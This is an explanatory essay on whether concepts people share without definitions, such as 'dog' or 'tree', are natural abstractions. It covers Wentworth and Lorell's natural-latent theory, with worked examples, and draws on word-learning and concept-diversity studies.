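# Are concepts that people share without formal definitions natural abstractions?

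## What a natural latent is, and what the question asks

People teach one another most of their concepts without defining them. A parent points at two or three dogs and says the word, and the child soon applies it correctly to dogs of other sizes and colours, though hardly anyone could state what makes something a dog. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, reason that if people can learn a concept from a few examples and no definition, regularities in the world must single it out. They conclude that other minds that study the same world would probably arrive at it too, and they call a concept with this property a natural abstraction.

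The question came up in connection with an idealised simulation of Earth that someone describes but never runs. In it, the people on a copy of Earth, taken at one moment, get as long as they need to reflect on what they want. People who hear the idea tend to feel that they understand it even though it has no formal definition, which made it look like a natural abstraction.

Here, a concept is a part of a mind's model of the world that summarises many particular things and helps to predict new ones. *A Test Suite for Concepts* uses the tree as its standard example. Someone who has the concept recognises trees they have never seen by using a compact structure rather than a record of every tree they have met. The mathematics treats a concept as a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity in the model that nobody observes directly but that explains or predicts what people do observe. The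 things they observe are the observables, X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ. For example, a baker might have one loaf on the upper shelf of an oven and another on the lower. The colour of each crust is an observable. The heat of the oven is a latent, and it explains why the two loaves tend to burn on the same day. A second baker might never think in degrees, and instead rank ovens by how many seconds a pinch of flour would take to brown in them. The two bakers predict the same crusts but have different ontologies, where an ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to model the world.

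Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have quite different internal structures. The alignment researchers Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take this point from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in *Natural Latents*. They also observe that people still manage to communicate through language. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word.

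A toy calculation shows how strong this argument is. Twenty yes-or-no features can describe about a million different objects. A rule for the word "dog" has to sort each of them into dog or not-dog, so there are roughly 2 to the power of a million possible rules, and each labelled example eliminates half of them. A learner who started with every rule equally open would need about a million examples. Children manage with a few, so they must start from a short list of candidate meanings, and the adults around them must have much the same list, or the children would keep choosing the wrong meaning. This is hard to dispute, but where the list comes from is still open. It could come from the structure of the world, from human eyes and brains, which are all built alike, or from a culture that parent and child share.

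### The hypothesis and its separate claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the view that the world mostly determines which concepts people share. John Wentworth, who has developed it over several years, summarizes it as two claims. The first is that most human concepts condense the information about some part of the world that is relevant far away from it, and the second is that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same concepts.

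The question combines three claims, some of which could be true without the others. The first, which is more about physics than about minds, is that the world has low-dimensional summaries, meaning that a few numbers about a complicated system are enough to predict most of its effects on distant things. The second is that many different minds learn those summaries. The third is that ordinary human concepts are among them. The world could have excellent summaries that people mostly miss, or human concepts could partly summarize the world and partly reflect human history.

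In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) draw finer distinctions. They regard some version of the claim about summaries as uncontentious. An engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logical circuit, and lose very little predictive power. To explain why different minds would pick the same summaries, they give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat is lost in noise before it can affect the mouse, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal, and would to almost any creature with almost any goal.

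The claim that minds converge breaks into several claims of different strength. The weakest is that most minds draw on the same fairly small stock of information. One observer of a rotating gear may track its speed and another its temperature, but nobody tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom. A stronger claim is that this information comes in roughly separate pieces. The weaker claim allows a mind to track only some weighted sum of the gear's speed and temperature, and since the weights can vary smoothly, there would be a continuum of such concepts. Wentworth's hypothesis denies that minds do this. A further claim is that if a general-purpose mind lacks a natural abstraction, it can learn it from very few examples, as a person who has never seen snow picks up the concept once it starts to fall. Finally, the class of minds in question has to include both human beings and machine-learning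 systems.

Easy communication supports some of these claims much more than others. Jenner and his co-authors count learning from one or a few examples as evidence "suggesting natural abstractions at least among humans", but they add that similarity between human minds is only weak evidence about minds in general. This seems right, and it is the first weakness in the inference. Two people who understand each other immediately belong to the same species, so their success is good evidence that humans share abstractions but rather poor evidence about whether other kinds of minds share them too.

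Jenner and colleagues also separate all of this from a further, mathematical hypothesis that natural abstractions are functions of information stored redundantly, in many places. Someone could accept that minds converge on the same abstractions but reject this description of them. When the review appeared, no theorem implied that minds converge or showed that abstractions come in separate pieces, and Jenner and colleagues advised readers to base their opinion on examples and experiments. Natural latents are one attempt at the mathematics. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the research area, lists others, including Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation", and estimates that between one and ten full-time researchers work in the area.

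### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell define a natural latent by two conditions, each of which relates a latent Λ to a stated set of observables.

Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent given the latent:

P[X, Λ] = P[Λ] · ∏ⱼ P[Xⱼ | Λ]

The left side is the joint probability of the observables and the latent. The right side is the probability of the latent's value, times the probability of each observable given that value. No term on the right involves more than one observable. For example, if two loaves have only the oven's heat in common, a baker who knows that heat learns nothing more about the lower loaf by looking at the upper one.

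Redundancy is the condition that each observable alone fixes the latent. For every i there is a function fᵢ such that

Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ)

Almost nothing in ordinary life meets this condition exactly, so an approximate version requires only that H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i. H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the entropy of Λ given Xᵢ, which measures in bits how much uncertainty about Λ remains after seeing Xᵢ. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and ε is the small error allowed. Mediation also has an approximate version, which limits, in bits, how far the true probabilities may differ from the product above.

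Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. A latent that records all of X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once the latent is known, X₁ adds no information about X₂. A latent that always takes the same value is trivially redundant. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. A viewer can read the colour off any small patch of the bicycle's frame, but the colour doesn't mediate between neighbouring patches, because they also share edges and shadows that it doesn't explain. A natural latent must meet both conditions, so it contains everything the observables have in common and nothing else.

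Often no natural latent exists. For two observables, Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when some quantity comes out the same whether it is computed from X₁ or from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that quantity. Their earlier work used a looser, "stochastic" latent, which did not have to be a fixed function of each observable. They believed they had proved that wherever the looser kind approximately exists, the stricter kind does too, but an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* withdraws that proof because of a fatal flaw. Some concepts may therefore be natural only in the looser sense, and for those the guarantee in the next few paragraphs is weaker.

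### Why a natural latent carries over from one mind to another

Suppose a speaker and a listener make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. The speaker has a latent Λ that satisfies redundancy, and the listener has a latent M, possibly of a completely different kind, that satisfies mediation. The central theorem of *Natural Latents* is that Λ must then be a function of M, so the listener's model already contains all the information in the speaker's concept.

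For two observables, and a Λ with a list of distinct possible values, the proof takes a few lines.

1. By redundancy, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) agree with probability 1. This is a fact about the observables alone, and the listener makes the same predictions about those, so it holds in the listener's model as well.
2. Fix any value m of the listener's latent. By mediation X₁ and X₂ are independent given M = m, and therefore f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
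3. Pick any value v, and let p be the probability, given m, that f₁(X₁) = v. Because the two functions always agree, p is also the probability that both equal v. Because they are independent, that probability is p · p. So p = p², and p is either 0 or 1.
4. Given m, then, exactly one value of Λ has probability 1. Call it g(m). This holds for every m, so Λ = g(M).

If both latents are natural, the theorem applies in each direction, so either one can be computed from the other, as with one baker's degrees and the other's seconds. The result also holds approximately. With an error of ε₁ on mediation and ε₂ on redundancy, Wentworth and Lorell show that M determines Λ to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. They still assume that the two minds agree exactly on the predictions, and the theorem is sensitive to small disagreements about them.

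The converse also holds. Suppose the speaker wants a guarantee that their latent is a function of the listener's, for every possible listener whose latent mediates. One such listener uses X₁ itself as a latent, which is clumsy but allowed, and another uses X₂. The speaker's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. So among latents that mediate, only the natural ones come with this guarantee.

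This helps a speaker and a listener communicate. If the speaker attaches a word to a natural latent, the listener doesn't have to build a new concept, and an example or two only has to show which thing already in the listener's model the word refers to. Wentworth and Lorell say that identifying the right thing is still hard and that the theorem doesn't do it. The theorem also doesn't make the translation easy to compute. Jenner and colleagues, writing about earlier results of the same family, point to cryptographic functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The output of such a function contains all the information in the input, but there is no practical way to recover the input from it. Two minds could be related in this way and still satisfy every condition above.

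The larger difficulty is that inferring a natural latent from easy communication reverses the theorem, which shows that a natural latent makes translation possible. The converse doesn't justify this inference, because it concerns a guarantee that translation will work with every possible listener. A parent teaching a child needs it to work with only one, who has the same kind of eyes and brain and a good deal of shared history. A concept could be easy for the parent to teach the child and still be impossible to convey to a listener built differently.

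Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuition for why minds would tend to hold natural latents. By the theorem, any latent that mediates contains at least as much information as the natural one. A mind that has to predict one part of the world from another, and has limited memory at some point in the process, would therefore do well to keep the natural latent, since it is the smallest summary that still allows the prediction. The intuition is plausible but unproven, and the hypothesis depends on it.

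### A loaded die and a box of gas

Suppose we roll a die of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 rolls and X₂ the second 500, and suppose the die in fact shows a six a quarter of the time. Each half will contain about 125 sixes, give or take ten. Somebody who sees only the first half might put the chance of a six at 24 per cent, and somebody who sees only the second might put it at 26, so redundancy holds approximately. A first half with many sixes gives someone who doesn't know the bias a reason to expect many in the second. Once they know the bias, the first half tells them nothing more about the second, so mediation holds exactly.

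No finite number of rolls determines a real-valued bias exactly, so the bias has to be rounded off before the redundancy can be stated in bits. Suppose the die is either fair or loaded in the way just described, with even odds, which makes one bit of uncertainty. A fair die yields about 83 sixes in 500 rolls and the loaded one about 125. Calling the die loaded whenever 104 or more sixes turn up gives the right answer about 99 times in 100, and less than a tenth of a bit of uncertainty remains after seeing either half. After a single roll, 0.99 of the original bit remains. So the loading of the die is a good natural latent over the two halves but isn't one at all over individual rolls, though the die and the rolls are the same. The error in Wentworth and Lorell's general theorem grows with the number of observables, and for this related reason they recommend grouping observables into large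 chunks.

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They flip it in two batches of 1,000 and take as the redundant latent the median of the first batch, which amounts to whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

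This holds even if the other observer doesn't think in terms of dice. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes one person who models a run of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and another who predicts the same numbers using a large neural network with messy internals. If some set of activations in the network mediates between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must encode the bias, possibly along with other information. If instead a researcher can estimate some activations from either hundred alone, those activations contain no more information than the bias does, and perhaps less, such as only how often the die shows a one or a two. Activations that meet both conditions contain the same information as the bias.

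The average energy of a gas qualifies as a natural latent for physical reasons. Suppose the observables are the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two small regions, some distance apart, in a sealed box of gas that has settled down. A cubic millimetre of ordinary air holds more than ten thousand million million molecules, so the average energy per molecule in one such region matches the average in the other to better than one part in ten million. Either region alone is enough to work it out, which satisfies the redundancy condition. The mediation condition holds because the motion of the molecules is chaotic. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about how the molecules were moving, so after a short time the detailed motion in one region is useless for predicting the detailed motion in the other, apart from quantities that collisions conserve. In a sealed box of known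 size, with a known number of molecules, that leaves the energy. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, stresses that this holds for a human being, an alien or a superintelligence, because even a superintelligence would have some uncertainty about the starting positions, and the collisions would amplify it. Almost nothing in this argument for a natural abstraction concerns minds, and it doesn't depend on how easily people talk about heat.

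### The questions for each concept

Everyday concepts are harder cases than dice and gases. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* says that concepts like cars, trees and orange-ness will probably need more complicated structures, with several latents that are natural over different things. It treats the single natural latent as a building block for these structures. Wentworth's 2025 plan calls natural latents a foothold, with more work still to do. For any given concept, then, three questions need answers.

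Whether a concept is natural can depend on how the observables are grouped, as the die example showed. Jenner and colleagues give a harder case, in which two particles are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. If the observables are the two positions, either one reveals which side both particles are on, so the side is redundant information. Physicists can just as readily describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and Jenner and colleagues argue that nothing is redundant in those terms. They know of no good theory for selecting the right variables. Nobody can therefore check a claim that a concept is natural unless the observables are specified.

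The question is whether the concept satisfies both mediation and redundancy over those observables, at least approximately. A concept can satisfy one without the other. If people can recognise it from many different clues, it is redundant, but it may not explain all the ways those clues are related. By the theorem, a listener whose own latent does explain those relations can still work out the speaker's concept, but that latent has to divide things up more finely than the concept does. If instead the concept mediates but can't be worked out from each observable alone, a listener might lack it altogether.

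The easy communication could have other explanations. Two people may share expectations about what a word is likely to mean, from their biology or upbringing, before anyone offers an example. The situation may leave so few plausible meanings that almost any gesture would do. Or the communication may have been less successful than it felt, since people can agree with the same phrase for years before a hard case shows that they meant different things by it.

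## Ordering an unfamiliar drink by pointing

A customer in a foreign bar sees somebody with a drink they don't recognise, points at it and asks for the same. The bartender points at a picture on the menu to check, and the customer says yes. The drink that arrives is what the customer expected. Wentworth and Lorell told this story in 2024 as a puzzle about concepts. Neither person has defined the drink and the customer has no name for it, yet they agree closely enough on which drinks count as the same kind. The order could easily have gone wrong if, for example, the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender by strength. The customer might then have asked for a blue drink and got a pink one with the same alcohol content.

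In Wentworth and Lorell's version, both people are Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that consider every computer program that could have produced their observations. They give shorter programs more weight and predict whatever the weighted programs predict. No real machine can do this, because no general method can tell which programs will ever finish running. The model is still useful for describing a mind with unlimited computing power and little built into it except a preference for simple explanations. If two such reasoners form the same category, human eyes and brains can't be the reason.

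### What two such reasoners would agree on

Wentworth and Lorell treat each glass in the bar as a long string of bits, xᵢ, that records everything the two reasoners observe about it. They restate mediation and redundancy in terms of description length. The latent Λ becomes a string of bits that several glasses share, such as a recipe, and φᵢ is the other information needed to reconstruct glass i, such as the position of each bubble.

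- Mediation: Λ together with φ₁, …, φₙ is about as short as any description of all the glasses.
- Redundancy: for each glass, Λ together with some remainder is about as short as any description of that glass alone.

Suppose a full description of one glass takes a million bits, of which 10,000 are the recipe and the rest are random detail. Describing ten glasses separately takes ten million bits, and writing the recipe only once saves 90,000 of them. If Λ contains the recipe and nothing else, it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. If Λ contained only half the recipe, the description of every glass would have to repeat the other half, wasting 45,000 bits, so mediation would fail. If Λ contained the whole recipe and also 5,000 bits about a straw in the first glass, the description of all ten would be no longer than with the recipe alone. But a description of the second glass alone would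 then include a straw that isn't in it, so redundancy would fail.

The theorem concerns a string Λ that satisfies mediation to within ε bits and a string Λ′ that satisfies redundancy to within ε′ bits:

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data on all the glasses, and K(Λ′ | Λ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs Λ′ when given Λ. The O means "up to a constant multiple". The logarithm adds little, since it is about 23 for ten million bits.

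The proof resembles the one for probabilities. Redundancy means that Λ′ is part of a nearly shortest description of each glass. Any object has few such descriptions, so a short program can find Λ′ by searching through them, starting from either glass. Mediation means that the two glasses share almost nothing beyond Λ that could shorten their joint description. If Λ′ contained 500 bits that Λ lacked, both glasses would contain those bits, and writing them once would shorten the description. Mediation allows this only within the permitted error.

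So if the customer's string and the bartender's string each satisfy both conditions, a short program converts either into the other. The bartender makes a new glass by combining his string with fresh random detail, and the customer's string describes that glass as well as the bartender's does.

Most bars serve more than one drink, so the two reasoners also have to agree on which glasses belong together. Wentworth and Lorell suppose that both look for a division in which each group has its own natural latent and glasses in different groups share no information. With eight glasses, the first, second, fifth and seventh might form one group, the third and fourth another, and the sixth and eighth a third. If such a division exists, there is only one, because two glasses belong in the same group exactly when they share information. When the customer points at the seventh glass, the bartender and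 the customer already group it with the same other glasses.

This works only if the two reasoners have a lot in common. They must use the same programming language, or translating between their languages adds error. They must have the same idea of what happens when somebody orders in a bar. They must also observe the same glasses, already separated from the tables and the people, which Wentworth and Lorell call their most egregious simplification. In the discussion of *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, another piece by Wentworth and Lorell, a commenter points out that a Solomonoff inductor predicts its own perceptions, and two people in the same room see everything from different angles. Such a reasoner might never arrive at a description of the room that doesn't depend on its own position.

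The drinks may not divide neatly into groups either. A gin and tonic shares its tonic with a vodka and tonic, which shares its vodka with a vodka and orange. By the rule above, all three belong in one group, but they have no ingredient in common, so no natural latent captures what the group's members share. Wentworth and Lorell answer that the reasoners look for structure after taking their background knowledge into account. Someone who already knows what gin, vodka and tonic are has much less left to explain. This is plausible, but it requires both reasoners to have the same background knowledge. Wentworth and Lorell guess that natural latents organise most of that knowledge too, which applies the same hypothesis to what the customer already knew.

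The unfamiliar drink is probably a natural latent, at least approximately, over the complete contents of glasses that one bar mixes to one recipe. A chemist could work out the recipe from any one glass, and somebody who knew the recipe would learn little about one glass from another. Redundancy is much less secure over what the customer can see from across the room, since a gin and tonic looks like a vodka and tonic. Every bit also counts equally in the theory, regardless of how much it matters. Beer and alcohol-free beer have nearly the same description, but a customer who is driving home cares mainly about the small part that differs.

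### How little a gesture can convey

The counting argument about the word "dog" also applies in the bar, and it doesn't need Solomonoff induction. If there are twenty glasses on the bar, the customer's category could include any combination of them, which gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible categories. Each yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so after the customer has labelled two glasses, 262,144 categories still fit. Exactly half of these include any given third glass, so a bartender who thought them all equally likely could do no better than chance at guessing whether it belongs.

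Pointing can convey somewhat more than a label, because the customer has chosen one glass out of twenty. That choice conveys at most 4.3 bits, so two such choices supply fewer than nine of the twenty bits needed to identify the category.

One or two gestures can therefore succeed reliably only if both people already favour a few categories. If only four were possible, two labels could be enough to choose among them. If the bartender and the customer both gave four categories 90 per cent of the probability and spread the rest over the other million, two well-chosen labels could still settle about nine orders in ten. They need a shared prior, meaning a common set of expectations, held before anybody points, about which meanings are likely.

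The bartender, like a baby who hasn't yet heard a word, can form most of those expectations without any labels. Another commenter on *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* divides the process into two stages. A child first forms the concept by seeing many teddy bears, and later attaches the word to it. We can therefore infer rather little about how the child forms the concept from how easily the child learns the word.

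### Whether concepts come in separate steps

Wentworth claims that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none lies arbitrarily close to another, and he uses this to explain why a rough gesture is enough. If he is right, a speaker who points in roughly the right direction picks out one concept, just as "the house on the hill" identifies a house if the hill has only one. He accepts that people on a tropical island may never form the concept of snow, and that some people make finer distinctions among kinds of snow than others do, but he denies that two people's intuitive notions of snow could differ by an arbitrarily small amount.

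Wentworth treats the small number of examples people need as evidence for this. It is some evidence, but separate steps are neither necessary nor sufficient for fast learning. Choosing among a million well-separated categories would still take twenty bits. And people can communicate quickly about something continuous if they only need to be roughly right. A guest who asks for the room to be "a bit warmer" will usually be satisfied with a range of temperatures, even if the host's idea of warmth differs by a degree.

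A better test would be to look at disagreements. If concepts vary in discrete steps, two people who use the same word should either agree on nearly all cases, apart from careless mistakes, or differ by a whole category. If concepts vary smoothly, many pairs of people should differ on only a few borderline cases, and in the same way each time they are asked.

### Where the shared expectations come from

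The counting argument shows that the customer and the bartender share a prior. To support natural abstractions, it must also show that the world gave them that prior. *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* at first drew the stronger conclusion that there can't be many possible meanings for words. A commenter objected with a game in which Alice has to find Bob somewhere in the galaxy, and messages must be kept short. Bob sends the words "the moon". Both of them come from Earth, so Alice knows which moon he means, and she also knows that it has only one habitable base. The galaxy still contains just as many places, but their shared history lets a few words pick out one of them. The reply accepted the basic point and limited the claim to meanings with significant prior probability.

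In a bar, pointing at a full glass is by convention a request for another drink of that kind. In a shop that sells glassware, pointing at the same full glass would be a request for the tumbler. Someone who knew everything about the physical contents of the glass would still need to know which kind of place they were in to understand the request.

People can grasp an unnatural category just as fast. Suppose a hotel puts a blue sticker on the drinks that come free with the room. A guest who sees two stickers and hears the word "included" understands at once, because of the stickers and what the guest already knows about hotels. The drinks may have nothing else in common, and the hotel may change the list tomorrow.

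The bartender may not need the customer's concept to serve the right drink. A vending machine with pictures on its buttons delivers the right drink because somebody matched the pictures to the cans. In a bar, people have already sorted the drinks into a menu, and choosing one of thirty items takes about five bits of information. A correct delivery shows that the request picked out the right item on that menu.

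To test the influence of culture, researchers could compare people from places with different drinks and different words for them. If they all sorted the same glasses alike, that would count against culture as the source, but their shared sense organs could still explain the agreement. To test the influence of biology, researchers would need learners with different senses, and would have to avoid teaching them human labels. They could also train artificial learners in worlds with different regularities, such as one where things of the same kind share a texture but not a shape. If the learners' expectations changed too, that would mean they came largely from the world.

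Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) developed models that learn the shape bias, the expectation that objects with the same name will have the same shape. A prior that makes later words easy to learn can therefore itself be learned, which weakens the case that it is innate. But children learn such expectations partly from how adults name objects, so a learned prior may still reflect a culture's choices about what to name.

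### Learning a word from one example or three

Studies of word learning show more clearly how much people learn from an example. Carey (2011), in *Beyond Fast Mapping*, describes a pilot study with fourteen children at an experimental preschool. Their teacher used "chromium" as a new word for olive green, and asked each child for "the chromium tray, not the red one". All fourteen brought the right tray. The children were in the bartender's position, and they needed to understand very little to bring the right thing. The teacher had ruled out one of the two trays, so a child could succeed while taking "chromium" to be a material, or a word for the other tray. In the later published study, many of the children correctly inferred that the word meant the colour, and about half remembered what it referred to about five weeks later.

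*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) tested how far people extend a new word. Twenty-two university students saw photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. A puppet who spoke another language used a made-up name, such as "fep", for either one object, such as a Dalmatian, or three. The three objects were of the same narrow kind (three Dalmatians), the same everyday kind (three different dogs) or the same broad kind (three different animals). The students then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures.

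In a version for 36 children aged three and four, the experimenter held up ten toys one at a time and asked whether each was a fep. Children who saw one example heard its name three times, so that they heard the word as often as children who saw three examples. The table gives the percentage of matching objects each group accepted, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

| Examples shown | Adults: same everyday kind | Adults: same broad kind | Children: same everyday kind | Children: same broad kind |
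|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76 | 9 | 40 | 17 |
| Three of one narrow kind | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Three of one everyday kind | 91 | 4 | 75 | 8 |
| Three of one broad kind | 91 | 87 | 88 | 62 |

After seeing one Dalmatian called a "fep", adults mostly took the word to mean something like "dog", and after seeing three, they took it to mean "Dalmatian". The two extra examples fit every meaning that the first one allowed, since three Dalmatians are also three dogs and three animals. Xu and Tenenbaum attribute the change to a suspicious coincidence. If "fep" meant any dog, three feps chosen at random would be unlikely to all be Dalmatians.

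In their model, the learner multiplies the prior probability of each meaning by the probability of drawing the examples at random from the objects it covers. For n examples, the second factor is (1/size)ⁿ, where size is the number of those objects. Suppose that "dog" covers twice as many objects as "Dalmatian", and that the learner starts out thinking "dog" three times as likely. After one Dalmatian, the odds are 3 to 2 in favour of "dog". After three, they are 3 to 8, so "Dalmatian" is more likely. Two or three examples can thus change which of the remaining meanings is most likely, as well as rule meanings out, provided the learner assumes that the speaker chose them at random from the objects the word covers.

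The learner still needs a prior to generalize from the examples. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that if a learner thought every set of objects was equally likely to be the word's meaning, the best guess would always be the set of exactly those objects already shown, and the learner would never apply the word to anything new. This is the counting argument again, within a model that fits what people do. But the model can't show where the prior comes from, because Xu and Tenenbaum built its list of candidate meanings from the participants' own ratings of which objects were similar. They say that priors "may be innate or acquired".

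After one example, adults extended the word to 76 per cent of the objects of the same everyday kind, and children to 40 per cent. In an earlier version, where children chose freely among 24 toys, the children's figure was 31 per cent. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have learned from long experience with words that a new name usually refers to the everyday kind. They say this needs more research, and young children may simply be more cautious in such a task. But if the suggestion is right, a single gesture works between adults partly because of a habit of language, which a mind that had studied the same dogs without learning a human language might lack.

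Spencer, Perone and colleagues dispute the Bayesian explanation. They argue that ordinary memory processes could produce the same narrowing, since how far people generalise depends on how varied the examples are and whether people see them together or one after another. The dispute matters less here than in psychology because, on either account, the learner brings a sense of which things are alike. The experiments don't show whether a very different learner would have the same sense.

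### Whether people mean the same thing

Everything so far has assumed that communication usually succeeds. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested how far people share the concepts behind common words. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked each of them 36 questions about one animal or one American politician, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Participants answered every question twice, and each time also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

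People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88 per cent of the time, so they weren't guessing. Marti and colleagues report that different people agreed 50 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 33 to 62 per cent for individual concepts, and conclude that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. These figures are hard to interpret because, on a question with two answers, two people picked at random from a large group will agree at least half the time on average, no matter how opinion is divided. The 33 per cent figure therefore can't be a simple rate of agreement.

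The rest of the analysis is more useful. Marti and colleagues grouped people by their patterns of answers, using a statistical method that prefers fewer groups and allows for inconsistent answering. They found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14 to 70 per cent for animals and 13 to 33 per cent for politicians. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether words such as "smart" applied to the same animals and politicians, produced similar numbers of groups. People agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but not on whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues note that some of this disagreement may be about the word "graceful".

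Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still call exactly the same birds penguins, so these results don't mean that people often misunderstand which bird someone is asking for. The study measures how people relate a concept to neighbouring ones, and this requires more agreement than ordering a drink at the bar does. The study also doesn't settle whether people's concepts differ in separate steps or gradually, because its method would sort people into groups either way.

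The participants' guesses about one another are more directly relevant to the inference from easy communication. When actual agreement was anywhere from almost zero to about 80 per cent, people consistently guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them. Even people whose answer was rare tended to think they were in the majority. Their guesses rose when agreement was nearly universal, so they weren't ignoring the question. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, had already reported that people are unaware that others don't always share their concepts. If people's sense of agreement stays much the same while actual agreement varies this widely, it is poor evidence that two people have the same concept.

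The customer in the bar has better evidence than a feeling, because they can see or taste a wrong drink within minutes and try again. But this checks only the cases that come up. Suppose the customer's category and the bartender's give the same result for 95 per cent of the orders that anyone is likely to place. Ten orders in a row will then go smoothly about 60 per cent of the time, and the two may never find out that they disagree about the other 5 per cent of orders.

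With many other concepts, people get no result that shows whether they understood each other. Two friends may agree that a third has been loyal without meeting a case that would show whether they mean the same thing by "loyal". The idealised simulation of Earth is even harder to check. Nobody will ever run it, so people who feel they have understood one another about it have no outcome to compare with what they expected.

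## Dogs, trees and other kinds of living thing

We can be more confident that people mean the same thing by "dog" than by "loyal", because somebody soon corrects a child who calls a fox a dog. This makes dogs and trees the usual examples of natural abstractions. It is less obvious whether they meet the mathematical conditions, partly because "dog" could refer to either of two latent variables. One is whether a particular animal is a dog, and its observables are features such as the animal's face, bark and DNA. The other is what dogs in general are like, and its observables are individual dogs.

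### What one dog reveals about dogs in general

If each observable is a single dog, the general properties of dogs fail the redundancy condition. Someone who had met only a dog that had lost a leg would conclude that dogs have three legs. Someone who had met only a Great Dane would be badly wrong about how much dogs weigh.

Wentworth fixes this by making each observable a large set of dogs, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000, picked at random without regard to breed. Batches of die rolls worked for the same reason. The table uses an invented population in which dogs weigh 20 kilograms on average, with a standard deviation of 12, and one in 200 has three legs.

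| Each observable is | Typical error in the average weight | Estimated share of dogs with three legs |
|---|---|---|
| One dog | 12 kg | 0% or 100% |
| 1,000 random dogs | 0.4 kg | 0.5%, give or take 0.2 |
| 10,000 random dogs | 0.1 kg | 0.5%, give or take 0.07 |

In any two sets of 1,000 dogs, the dogs normally have four legs and the average weight is nearly the same. The proportion with three legs can easily differ by a factor of two. Rare properties become redundant only in larger sets, so the size of the sets affects how much of "what dogs are like" counts as natural.

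A short list of averages isn't enough for mediation. If the list gave the average weight and the share of dogs with drooping ears, but not whether heavy dogs tend to have drooping ears, the first set of dogs would still help to predict the second. The latent has to include how features correlate, how common each breed is, and eventually the statistics of a genome about 2.4 billion letters long. The sets also have to be random, because two sets drawn from the same few litters would share family traits that aren't general properties of dogs.

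Nobody knows all this. People seem to have something closer to a placeholder. They assume that dogs have a great deal in common, know a small part of it, and expect to learn more by studying more dogs. Researchers who work on natural latents consider it an open question why people organise their thinking around a quantity whose value they mostly don't know. The placeholder helps explain how two people can share the concept but hold different beliefs about dogs, since both can attach the word to the same latent and know different parts of its value.

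Language also provides an argument for the redundancy condition. Two people who talk about dogs have nearly always met different dogs, so the word is useful to both only if it refers to something each could estimate from their own experience. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that a natural latent, where one exists, is the most informative quantity of this kind. If words carried as much information as they could under this constraint, they would name natural latents. But words don't have to be that informative. Two people with different experience can also agree about "animal", which is much less informative than "dog", and they use both words.

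### Choosing the animals and the properties

The definition looks circular, because drawing a random set of dogs seems to require already knowing which animals are dogs. Standard clustering methods have the same circularity, since they define each group's average by its members and its members by its average. They usually resolve it by updating the two in turn.

Suppose six animals weigh 3, 4, 5, 25, 30 and 35 kilograms, and a program sorts them into two groups, starting from the poor guess that the groups' averages are 3 and 4. It assigns each animal to the nearer average, which leaves the lightest animal alone and puts the other five together. The averages are now 3 and 19.8. On the next pass the three light animals go together, the averages become 4 and 30, and after that nothing changes. Starting from 30 and 35 leads to the same groups. Two definitions that refer to each other can therefore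 have a definite solution, just as two equations in two unknowns can. Sometimes there are several solutions, but typically not many.

This doesn't explain why the program compared weights. Sorting animals by weight would put a chihuahua with the cats. Choosing to compare fur, barking and DNA seems to require already having the concept of a dog, since there are endlessly many other properties to choose from, such as an animal's distance from the nearest postbox. The reply is that the choice hardly matters for a good concept, because most varied selections of properties produce the same group.

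"Dog" seems to be a natural abstraction, for a reason that doesn't depend on human minds. Animals inherit thousands of traits together from ancestors that bred mostly with one another, so nearly any large selection of inherited traits will separate dogs from cats. "Tree" is a much weaker case. An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine, and many separate lineages of plants have evolved tall woody trunks. A program that compared DNA would not group oaks with pines and leave out strawberries, but one that compared height, trunks and lifespan would. "Tree" still reflects something in the world, because plants everywhere compete for light and a trunk helps them reach it. But a mind arrives at the concept only if it compares plants by their shape and way of life.

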